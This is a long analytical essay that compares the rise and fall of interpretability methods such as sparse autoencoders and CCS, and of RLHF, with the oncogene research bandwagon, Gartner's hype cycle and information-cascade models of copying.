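### What each group gained

The sixth stage is the most useful for comparison with other fields, because Fujimura asks what each group gained by joining. Virologists needed a new project. Since 1964 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, had run a large programme on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. The evidence for this was poor, a committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and the NCI broke it up in 1980. Oncogenes let virologists apply much of their existing knowledge to a question about human cancer. Molecular biologists gained entry to a field where the NCI alone had $1.2 billion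 to spend in 1984.

The NCI also had its past spending on virus research to defend. Its director, Vincent DeVita, wrote in 1984 that the virus programme had cost almost $1 billion and that the knowledge gained from it would justify the institute's whole cancer budget since 1971. He also told Fujimura that he used oncogenes to ask Congress for money. He said members would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, so he would instead point at one of them and say that they both carried genes believed to cause cancer.

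The budget was not expected to grow, so other research had to shrink. DeVita said in 1983 that the NCI had cut chemotherapy research by about 30 per cent in six years. Fujimura presents this cut as a result of the shift to oncogene research, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the rest of her account. DeVita said some of the chemotherapy work was no longer needed, and the cuts began around 1977, before most of the important oncogene results.

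Students had simpler reasons. One was studying immunology when his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." He wrote a grant application and changed his thesis topic, reasoning that he could change it again later. Oncogene projects also gave results quickly, and most researchers in the area published between two and fifteen articles a year. A senior scientist complained that new assistant professors have to produce data on very little money to win a first grant, so they avoid the hard, fundamental problems and take a small piece of the popular one.

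Established laboratories could join without giving up their old work. The head of a radiation research laboratory, for example, sent a student to a neighbouring laboratory to learn the techniques. Drug companies invested because they feared being late. The founder of Oncor, a company that sold oncogene materials, admitted there was "no clear-cut link between oncogenes and clinical claims" and said he was gambling that one would appear. Meanwhile, he sold his products to basic researchers, so the company could earn money before the theory had helped any patient.

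By 1984, in the seventh stage, the process sustained itself. Early joiners had created grants, posts, training and cheap supplies, which attracted more people, who created more of them. Fujimura calls this a snowball effect and says researchers now joined primarily because it was a bandwagon. Most of her evidence points to something other than the herding this suggests. The immunology student went where there was funding, and he would presumably have done the same if a single rich donor had provided it and nobody else had worked on oncogenes. The awed conference audience is a better candidate for herding, because its members had no judgement of their own and relied on other scientists' enthusiasm.

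### From one case to predictions

Fujimura studied a single, successful bandwagon. She did not compare its package of theory and methods with one that had equally good tools and an equally broad theory but attracted few people, so she can't show that the package caused the bandwagon. Her funding figures end while spending was still rising, and she offers no account of decline. She acknowledges some of these limits in a footnote, where she calls it "an empirical question" whether such packages matter as much in other bandwagons.

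SAEs are a reasonable test case because they also joined a theory to a tool. The theory is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed it for image models in 2020, and Anthropic studied it in small artificial networks in 2022. If it is correct, researchers can't understand a model by looking at single neurons and need a tool to separate the concepts.

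SAEs were meant to do that, and within about a year they were easy to obtain. Researchers published their training code, and a free software library, SAELens, let others train an SAE or load a finished one. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 trained SAEs for its Gemma models. Anyone could look up a feature on the website Neuronpedia and read the texts that activated it. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, included exercises on SAEs. These resources correspond closely to what Fujimura found in biology, with the course exercises serving the same purpose as the recipe manual and Gemma Scope the same purpose as the non-profit supplier of DNA samples.

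Her account implies five things about how SAEs should have spread, and each could have turned out to be wrong.

**Few people should join while half of the package is missing.** The history of SAEs fits this prediction. Interpretability researchers knew about superposition for about three years before SAEs, and it led many of them to think that detailed understanding was out of reach. Interest rose quickly once there was a tool. But the papers that introduced the tool also contained the first encouraging results, and researchers might reasonably have joined because of those results alone. Interest had also begun to rise in late 2023, before Gemma Scope and most of the teaching material existed, so these more polished tools may have helped the bandwagon grow but can't have started it.

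**Outsiders should be able to join with little retraining.** SAEs fit this in part. *Feature Integration Spaces*, an SAE paper at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, lists Claflin's affiliation as "Independent Researcher". That would be unusual in oncogene research, even though enzymes could be bought by mail order. Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, also worked on models of DNA with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Otherwise, SAEs seem to have drawn mostly young researchers already interested in how AI models work, whereas oncogenes drew established scientists from several disciplines.

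Mentorship is a competing explanation for the newcomers. agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he mentored. A good mentor with many students can fill a research area whether or not the tools are convenient. If mentorship was the main cause, students of equally popular mentors who disliked SAEs should have stayed away from them despite having the same free software, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

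**Newcomers should choose the problems that the package makes doable, even when other problems matter more.** Of the five predictions, this one fits SAEs best. Inventing a new kind of SAE was an almost ideal doable problem, because a researcher could change the training method, measure how accurate and how sparse the result was, and publish an improvement. agarriga lists several inventions from this period, including "ghost grads", which kept features from going permanently silent during training, Top-K SAEs, which used only a set number of the most active features, and crosscoders, which were trained on several models at once to find the concepts they shared. Even so, agarriga says that SAEs explain only about 80 per cent of a model's activity.

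Testing whether any of this helped with a practical task was much harder. A researcher had to choose a task, build strong alternatives for comparison, and risk finding that SAEs were no use. Google DeepMind's team, which had done a lot of the work on better SAEs, later concluded that it had been improving numbers without knowing what they meant. This resembles the problem the senior scientist complained about in oncogene research.

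**If SAEs spread as a bandwagon, different groups should have joined for different reasons, and some should have gained whether or not the method worked.** Students gained a project they could finish and publish. The clearest example of a supplier is Goodfire, which trained SAEs on the open model Llama 3 8B and released an interface for adjusting the model's behaviour through its features. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes this work. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* summarises an interview in which Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed breakthrough results in resolving superposition with SAEs. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the SAE interface.

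OpenAI still explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata has recently argued that researchers never needed SAEs. Goodfire therefore seems to have gained from SAEs the way Oncor hoped to gain from oncogenes, by building skills and a reputation early, and it kept both when the method fell out of favour. No funder seems to have used SAEs to defend earlier spending, as DeVita did with oncogene research. Much of the SAE research took place inside companies that paid for it themselves and did not have to justify it to Congress.

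Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't fit the prediction that bad results should do little to slow a method once it has caught on. Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority ten months after the method's greatest success, and other researchers quickly became more pessimistic too.

The difference may be explained by how hard it is to leave each field. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, the oldest and largest American hospital and research complex devoted to cancer, appointed a molecular biologist as its head, who then replaced the old leadership with other molecular biologists. An institution that has done this can't easily go back to immunology. A team that works on SAEs can reuse almost everything it has, since the same computers, models and programming skills serve equally well for training probes. Fujimura stresses that routine tools make it easy to enter an area,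 and they should also make it easy to leave, at least where few people have built careers or bought machines that depend on staying.

### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata's October 2026 essay attacked the theoretical half of the package. The evidence that persuaded many researchers of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

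A second piece of evidence was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing car information in the dog neurons to save space. That only makes sense if later neurons retrieve the information, and Cammarata now says that none do. He and Olah published only one example, and he knows of no other with the right structure.

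He also retrained the network with newer design features, without changing its size or its training images. His team had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the original's last layer, but in the new version they could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent. He blames the earlier difficulty on faults in the network's design and on weak tools. He argues that a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often developed from a single starting point. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

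In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied in one language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where it fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

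Some critics thought this far too optimistic. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata himself has said that some readers took his claims too far.

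*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed criticism. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep for each token when all are allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a part of their model that is active for every token. Including it raised the share of neurons kept under the same rule from about 8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

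These figures are weaker evidence against the claim that individual neurons have single jobs, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A large model might need 286,000 neurons for one token, and each might still be easy to describe. The figures show that reading a whole network neuron by neuron would be an enormous task, which is closer to Hilton's complaint.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts the Goodfire results come from, and suggests repeating them on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. That seems fair, because safety researchers mostly care about what a model does in unfamiliar situations.

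Cammarata also has support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This support is only partly independent, because they did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. In Part 2, which tested neurons on safety tasks, the neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Like SAEs before them, though, they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

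How much this argument matters for SAEs depends on which part of the model it concerns. A language model passes information between its layers in a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which neurons read from and add to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers can read neurons directly but may still need a tool to separate the concepts in the residual stream. Many of the best-known SAEs work there, including the one behind Golden Gate Claude. But she also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, so her view only partly supports using SAEs on the residual stream.

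### When the theory is in doubt and the tools remain

Fujimura's account doesn't cover a package that loses its theory but keeps its tools. Newcomers used the theory to choose which questions to ask with the tools, so the account suggests that without the theory they would run out of obvious projects, even though the tools should still work and still be free.

Later cancer research tested this. In 1986 biologists identified the first tumour suppressor genes, which promote cancer when they stop working, so oncogenes were at best half of the explanation. Biologists later sequenced tumours from about 20,000 patients and found many more relevant genes than the handful they had expected. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (2025) quotes Weinberg's 2014 recollection of a momentary "illusion" in 1982 that cancer was as simple as it could be. The review opposes the view of cancer as a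 disease of mutations, so it may dwell on disappointments, but Weinberg was one of the theory's founders. Biologists used the DNA tools even more widely as the theory became more complicated, and the tools produced much of the evidence that complicated it.

SAE research depends more on its theory than cancer genetics does. A gene's sequence can be correct even if the gene doesn't cause cancer, but an SAE's features are a list of the model's concepts only if the model stores concepts roughly as the theory describes. If it doesn't, researchers can still use the features to look for odd patterns in data, which is close to what Google DeepMind now recommends, but they can no longer assume that the features are the real components of the model's computation.

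Some people who like the tool have therefore proposed changing the theory. agarriga suggests that SAEs may "just start working" once someone finds a better account of how models represent concepts, and mentions one in which a concept is a point between several extreme examples instead of a direction. Claflin proposes that models use a second kind of code alongside the one that SAEs look for. These proposals may be right, but Fujimura's view of science as work would also lead us to expect them, since people who have learned to use a tool have a reason to look for a theory that makes sense of it.

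However, the doubts about superposition can't explain why SAEs lost popularity. Researchers left the package because the tool disappointed them, before the public attack on the theory. Google DeepMind announced 19 months before Cammarata's essay that it was changing its priorities, mainly because SAEs had done badly on practical tasks. Sharkey's group had left for theoretical reasons, but its objections were different.

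### CCS and RLHF

CCS had many features of a good package. It combined a simple theory, that a model represents what is true and does so consistently, with a classifier that a student could train quickly on an ordinary open model, and its inventors published their code. Yet it attracted a much smaller following than SAEs. It is therefore the closest case here to the comparison missing from Fujimura's study, an appealing package that took few resources to adopt but didn't become a large bandwagon.

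One explanation that fits her account is that CCS had a narrow theory. It was meant to find a single property, truth, while SAEs were meant to find every concept in a model, which gave newcomers far more to do. But within a year, researchers also proved that CCS's training objective can't single out truth, which would discourage people however good the package was. One case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

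RLHF fits her account worst. OpenAI published code for training language models on human preferences in 2019, but there was no rush to use it. The method stayed expensive because a developer needed a large model and many paid human judges. Anthropic and DeepMind nevertheless trained language models with it in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and other companies followed once they had seen what the method could do in ChatGPT. Cheap tools, such as free software, shared sets of human comparisons and simpler algorithms like DPO, became common after that. These tools probably explain how RLHF spread from a few rich companies to universities and small developers, but they can't explain why the first companies paid for the method before anyone had made it easy to use.

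## Do methods really pass through a hype cycle?

Fujimura explains how a bandwagon grows but not how it declines. The hype cycle covers the decline and what follows it. If alignment methods follow this cycle, researchers who gave up on SAEs in 2025 may have done so too early, because the low point is the third of five phases and the fourth is a recovery.

Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined Gartner the year before, drew the curve for a one-off report in 1995. She had noticed that excitement about new technologies ran ahead of results, collapsed, and later returned in a more sober form. She looked to *The Pilgrim's Progress* for the names of the stages. In John Bunyan's seventeenth-century allegory, the hero struggles through places like the Slough of Despond. Clients liked the chart, and Gartner made it an annual publication. The curve ends on a plateau and doesn't return to its start,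 so it isn't a cycle despite its name.

### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, list signs by which a company can tell where a technology stands.

| Phase | Publicity | Products and suppliers | Share of intended users who have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger") | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts interest | Laboratory prototypes, nothing usable | None |
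| Peak of inflated expectations | Mass media coverage, then the first negative stories | Many start-ups; early products are expensive and need customising | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Little, apart from cautionary tales | Suppliers merge or fail; survivors improve their products | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Sometimes a second, smaller peak | Second- and third-generation products | Rises from under 5% to about 30% |
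| Plateau of productivity | Fades as the technology becomes ordinary | Products that work "out of the box" | About 30% and rising |

Linden and Fenn give the two rises different causes. Journalists speculating about a technology's prospects produce the first. Bluetooth was at this stage in 2002, when a wireless headset cost $200, although the analysts expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5. After the first rise, customers push the early products to their limits, the products fail in public, and press coverage turns negative. The surviving suppliers learn from the complaints and make better products, whose performance and sales drive the second rise.

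According to Linden and Fenn, most technologies follow this pattern because human attitudes stay the same whatever the technology. They estimate that "normal" technologies take five to eight years to pass through it, "long-fuse" ones such as e-mail take one or two decades, and "fast-track" ones take two to four years. Gartner's current estimate is shorter. Notes accompanying its *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese-language report on AI technologies, give three to five years as common and add that "some fall off along the way".

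The 2003 report also names the exceptions. Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly, and AI is one of the examples. "Ghosts" work but attract too few customers, "extinct" technologies usually lose to a competitor, and others shrink to a niche, as expert systems had done by 2003. All of these outcomes do happen, but with them included, an analyst can fit a technology into the model whether it rises, falls and recovers, rises and vanishes, rises repeatedly or never peaks.

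### One curve made from two

The hype cycle's shape is the sum of two curves. A bell curve represents expectations, which swell and then collapse. An S-curve represents technical maturity, which grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The bell curve produces the peak, and the S-curve produces the later slope and plateau. The trough comes between them, when expectations have collapsed but maturity is still low.

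The sum is hard to interpret. Suppose a yearly survey scores people's hopes for a technology out of 100, and engineers score its maturity.

| Year | Expectation | Maturity, out of 100 | Sum | Sum if engineers score maturity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 6 |

The fourth column has the peak, trough and recovery of a hype cycle, but the recovery comes entirely from maturity, since expectations fall to zero and stay there. The last column shows the same technology and the same opinions, but the recovery almost disappears because the engineers used a different scale. No scale is correct, because expectations and maturity have no common unit.

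Gartner's own descriptions of the chart reflect this confusion. Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003, but its 2025 notes describe the axis as measuring expectations. Linden and Fenn also explain that analysts place a young technology mainly by how much hype it has and an older one mainly by its maturity and adoption. The meaning of the height therefore changes around the trough, where a reader most wants to know whether hopes have come back.

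A defender could reply that hopes respond to results, so people become optimistic again when a technology starts to work. That is a better theory, and researchers have begun to model it. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates a market in which expectations follow perceived performance, the media exaggerate them, and sales pay for further development. The simulation produces an overshoot, a slowdown and a recovery. The depth and timing of the disappointment depend heavily on how strongly the media react, how slowly people revise their hopes and how fast the technology improves. The model has not yet been fitted to any industry, so it shows that a hype cycle can arise from such causes but not that it usually does.

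Using another model, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype cycle, including the second rise. If they are right, renewed enthusiasm for a method does not by itself show that the method has improved.

### How often the whole curve appears

Martin Steinert has tested the model twice. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) collected Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which cover 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and asked the firm to base it on an explicit mathematical model.

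Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older life-cycle models such as the S-curve. Researchers could then study hype without necessarily adopting Gartner's curve.

Technologies can also move backwards on Gartner's charts. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner had returned "cloud AI services" from the slope to the trough that year. Gartner explained that many new services built on generative AI had come to market and that customers had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. The label had come to cover different products. Someone who follows a label over several years may therefore be watching people become disappointed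 with one technology, or watching another technology replace it under the same name.

Other checks have looked at technologies from many industries. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's past charts himself after finding no existing review. He found that few technologies had followed a recognisable curve, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early. Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming had become too common to remark on, "emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition, which had seemed nearly ready in 1995, had needed decades more.

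*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) gives the most useful estimate. It traced breakthrough technologies over time and judged that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Many others become widely used without going through this cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half ever enter the trough, since four tenths of a half is a fifth.

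Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature again in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* and found fault with how Gartner gathers information and how much the curve simplifies events. They called for a mathematical version tested against data, as Steinert and Leifer had fifteen years earlier.

### Why people still use it

The model's defenders can say it was never meant as a law. Gartner sells advice to companies, and it is sensible to tell them not to buy a technology just because everyone is excited about it, or ignore one just because everyone is disappointed. Linden and Fenn recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies. They think the curve is most useful for explaining to a company's managers why its planners are less excited about a technology than the press is.

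Waiting for evidence before buying makes sense whether or not hopes later recover, but holding on through the trough makes sense only if recovery is reasonably likely. By The Economist's estimate, it is less likely than not. This advice is also hard to follow in practice, because nobody can be sure that expectations have peaked until they have fallen.

The curve may also influence what it describes. Steinert and Leifer note that it strongly affects the investment decisions of large companies. If managers postpone buying a technology because a chart places it at the peak, sales will disappoint and the chart will seem to have been right. This problem hardly arises with alignment methods, since it is unlikely that any laboratory dropped SAEs because of a Gartner chart.

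Sociologists have a more serious case for studying hype, though not for the particular curve. Their work, usually called the sociology of expectations, argues that shared hopes change what people do. Shi and Herniman review several of these studies. On this account, people have to decide based on what a very new technology might do, because nobody can measure how well it will eventually perform. Once enough people repeat the same promise, it becomes a common point of reference. A company can then invest on the assumption that suppliers, funders and regulators are planning for the same future, and engineers get time and money to work before they have results.

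People who accepted money because of the promise then have to show progress, and people who planned around it start asking for results. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe an expectation as a structure that people sketch in advance and then have to fill. If related projects give bad results, the shared hope can collapse quickly because everyone was relying on it. Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs examined several thousand public statements made between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of such swings in expectations for all three biofuel technologies they studied in the Netherlands.

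This describes SAEs fairly well. In papers from 2023 and 2024, researchers promised a way to list the concepts inside a model, and the work attracted time, computers and students before anyone had shown a practical benefit. Google DeepMind's team asked for delivery on that promise in 2025, arguing that SAEs should by then be useful for something measurable. But the sociology explains only the rise and the demand for results. Whether hopes return afterwards depends on what the technology turns out to do.

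Case studies support this looser view. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. They concluded that the shape of hype varies a great deal, and that how well a field copes with disappointment depends partly on how hopes at different levels interact, such as those for one project and those for the whole field. Ruef and Markard (2010) found that attention to stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings with heat and power, fell sharply while innovation work on them continued.

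Similarly, hopes for CCS collapsed after December 2023, but researchers kept trying to detect deception from a model's internal activity, using probes trained on labelled examples instead. A chart of "lie detection from internal activity" might therefore show no trough, even though a chart of CCS would show a failure.

### RLHF and CCS on the curve

Any method that became popular and later drew criticism will show a peak and a fall, so the main test of the hype cycle is whether a recovery follows.

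RLHF can't be used to test whether methods recover after a fall, because its use never fell. It doesn't fit the earlier phases of the hype cycle either. Gartner expects excitement to peak when almost nobody has adopted the technology, whereas excitement about RLHF peaked while the leading developers were all adopting it. Linden and Fenn allow for early adoption, and give text messaging as an example, but they describe such technologies as passing through the cycle in two to four years without much publicity. RLHF spent almost five years in obscurity and then became famous as the method behind ChatGPT. One could still call it fast by counting from March 2022, but that would ignore the first half of its history.

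CCS rose and fell. It has shown no sign of recovery in the three years since the proof against it, and there is reason not to expect one. In Gartner's account, technologies recover because suppliers fix the faults of the first generation. But the proof showed that the fault in CCS lies in its training penalty, which a classifier can satisfy perfectly without representing truth. Better engineering can't fix that. A researcher would have to add a requirement that picks out truth, and the result would arguably be a new method.

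This suggests that the right response to a trough depends on its cause, which the hype cycle leaves out. Researchers have reason to wait if the trough comes from clumsy early products, but to abandon the method if the basic idea is flawed. Press coverage and opinion may look the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the curve which kind of trough a method is in.

### SAEs as tools for discovery

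SAEs are the real test of the hype cycle model because their popularity fell sharply in 2025, though nobody has proved that they can't work and they have capable defenders. In *Position* (2025, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that researchers had been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task.

Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A known concept is one a researcher can name before she starts, as when she wants to know whether a text mentions dogs or wants a model to flatter its users less. The disappointing results on detecting, steering and removing concepts all came from tasks involving known concepts, and Peng and colleagues think the reasons are simple. An SAE's copy of a model's activity contains less information than the original, so a probe on the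 original has an advantage. And the easiest way to make a chatbot talk about something is to ask it to, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions.

Now suppose she wants to know what popular news headlines have in common. She has no concept to train a probe on, because the concept is the answer she is looking for. It may be a familiar one, such as surprise. It is "unknown" only in the sense that she didn't know in advance that it was the one that mattered.

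Peng and colleagues rely on an earlier study by Movva and colleagues, which uses an SAE to form hypotheses about which headlines get more attention. A language model turns each headline into a list of numbers, and the SAE converts each list into a few active features. The researcher keeps the features that best predict how much attention a headline received. Another language model then reads headlines that strongly activate each of these features and describes what they share. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

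Their other main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers used close relatives of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyme. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for rabbits and another for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had chosen the ending in advance, and experiments in which the researchers altered the model's activity supported the idea. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in a poem.

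Movva and colleagues also used SAEs to study RLHF, looking for features that predicted which of two answers people would choose. People often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability, so a developer who trained a model on these choices without checking them would be rewarding toxicity.

Errors do less damage when SAEs are used for discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests is a poor detector of protests, but it is still useful as a source of ideas, because the researcher can then label all the headlines directly and check whether protests attract clicks without the SAE. Much of the criticism in the earlier sections therefore doesn't apply to discovery. If someone checks every suggestion by other means, it doesn't matter whether the features are the model's true components or whether superposition is real.

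The distinction still has weaknesses. Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which results were good and which were bad, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. They accept that the line isn't sharp, since some newer work finds SAEs competitive on known concepts too. Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the study behind one of their two main successes. The comparisons will also become dated. Researchers who tested SAEs on known concepts repeatedly found that an early advantage disappeared when they tried a stronger alternative, and the same could happen here. A language model in late 2026 can process far more text, and do it better, than the ones that lost to SAEs at proposing hypotheses. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in sentences, compete with SAEs at exploring that activity.

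Some evidence comes from people with no obvious reason to favour SAEs. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, but that December he was an author of a paper on using SAEs to analyse collections of text. He and his co-authors used them to find how different models' outputs differ, which is a discovery task.

### Recovery or retreat to a niche

Whether this counts as a recovery depends on which hope for SAEs we mean. In 2024 many researchers hoped that SAEs would break a model down into all its concepts, so that people could check what it was thinking. Peng and colleagues propose a tool that suggests things worth checking, rather than trying to revive that hope. Many of the uses they list are outside AI safety, such as finding which symptoms in medical records predict an illness or what information judges use when they set bail.

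Linden and Fenn wrote that a technology's intended users may change, and that some technologies succeed "only in niche applications". By that description, SAEs have so far retreated to a niche. It may be a good one, and a social scientist with a million speeches to analyse has no reason to care what SAEs were originally for. But someone who kept working on SAEs through 2025 because she expected the original hope to return has not been proved right.

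The timing also fits a retreat better than a recovery. In Gartner's account, the slope comes after the trough, as improved products win people back. Peng and colleagues first released their paper in June 2025, three months after DeepMind's announcement, and the main successes they cite were already public by then. Nobody had improved SAEs in the meantime. The paper offered a way to reconcile good and bad results that already existed side by side.

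Peng and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts, which matters a lot for AI safety. A developer who wants to block requests for help with biological weapons knows what to look for, and a probe is probably the better tool. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with a new model, but has no list of possible faults, needs a way to discover them. Both jobs are necessary. If discovery proves as important as detecting known concepts, and SAEs turn out to be the best tool for it, their niche could become large enough to count as a recovery.

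### Setting a date

Someone who still holds the original hope can answer all of this by saying that SAEs are only in the trough. That claim can't be refuted as it stands, because if hopes don't rise next year, a believer can say that SAEs are still in the trough. Gartner's range of speeds makes this worse, because when one schedule runs out, a believer can switch to a slower one.

| Gartner's time for the whole curve | SAEs, from September 2023 | CCS, from December 2022 |
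|---|---|---|
| Three to five years (2025 notes) | September 2026 to September 2028 | December 2025 to December 2027 |
| Five to eight years ("normal", 2003) | September 2028 to September 2031 | December 2027 to December 2030 |
| One to two decades ("long-fuse", 2003) | September 2033 to September 2043 | December 2032 to December 2042 |

On the slowest schedule, even CCS could take until 2042 to complete the hype cycle, although nobody seems to expect anything of it. The shortest schedule is the fairest for research in which an experiment can take only days, and an even shorter one could be justified.

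A refutable claim would specify a date, a group of users and a level of use. Gartner puts mainstream adoption at about 30 per cent of the intended users. For SAEs, the intended users might be the developers that publish safety tests of their new models. The claim would then be that by September 2028 at least 30 per cent of those developers will report using SAEs to search a model for problems they had not thought of. Without further information, The Economist's figures suggest that a technology in the trough has about a 40 per cent chance of recovering, but those figures come from technologies with paying customers and may not apply to research methods.

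Use alone wouldn't show that the method's recovery was justified, since developers might copy one another. A better test would be to hide several faults in a model and give one group of investigators SAEs and another the best available alternatives, without telling either group what to look for. If the group with SAEs found more of the faults in the same time, that would justify a second rise in their use for the purpose Peng and colleagues propose.

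## When is it reasonable to copy other researchers' choices, and when does copying go wrong?

Copying other developers can be reasonable. A team that can't spare a month to test a method learns something about it from seeing a capable rival use it. But two 1992 papers independently showed that even sensible copying like this can lead a whole group to the wrong choice.

Banerjee illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each has also had one private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person sees him choose A. Her own tip cancels out his, so she goes by the 51 per cent chance and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her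 choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred people eat at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

### The model with numbers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a slightly different model that is easy to apply to research. In it, researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability p. She can see what everyone before her chose, but not the results of their trials. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

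Suppose p is 0.7 and the method is good. The first researcher has only her own trial, so she adopts with probability 0.7. The second can infer her result from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own trial agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the two results cancel out.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 0.595 |
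| Both reject | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 0.195 |
| They differ | (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) + (0.3 × 0.7 × ½) | 0.21 |

Suppose that both adopted and the third researcher's trial is unfavourable. Two adoptions have a probability of 0.595 if the method is good and, by symmetry, 0.195 if it is bad. Her unfavourable result has a probability of 0.3 if the method is good and 0.7 if it is bad. Multiplying gives 0.179 for a good method and 0.137 for a bad one, so the method is still about 57 per cent likely to be good, and she adopts it despite her own result. The fourth researcher knows that she would have adopted it whatever her trial showed, so learns nothing from her choice and also adopts it regardless of the fourth trial's result. This is an information cascade, and in the model it never ends by itself.

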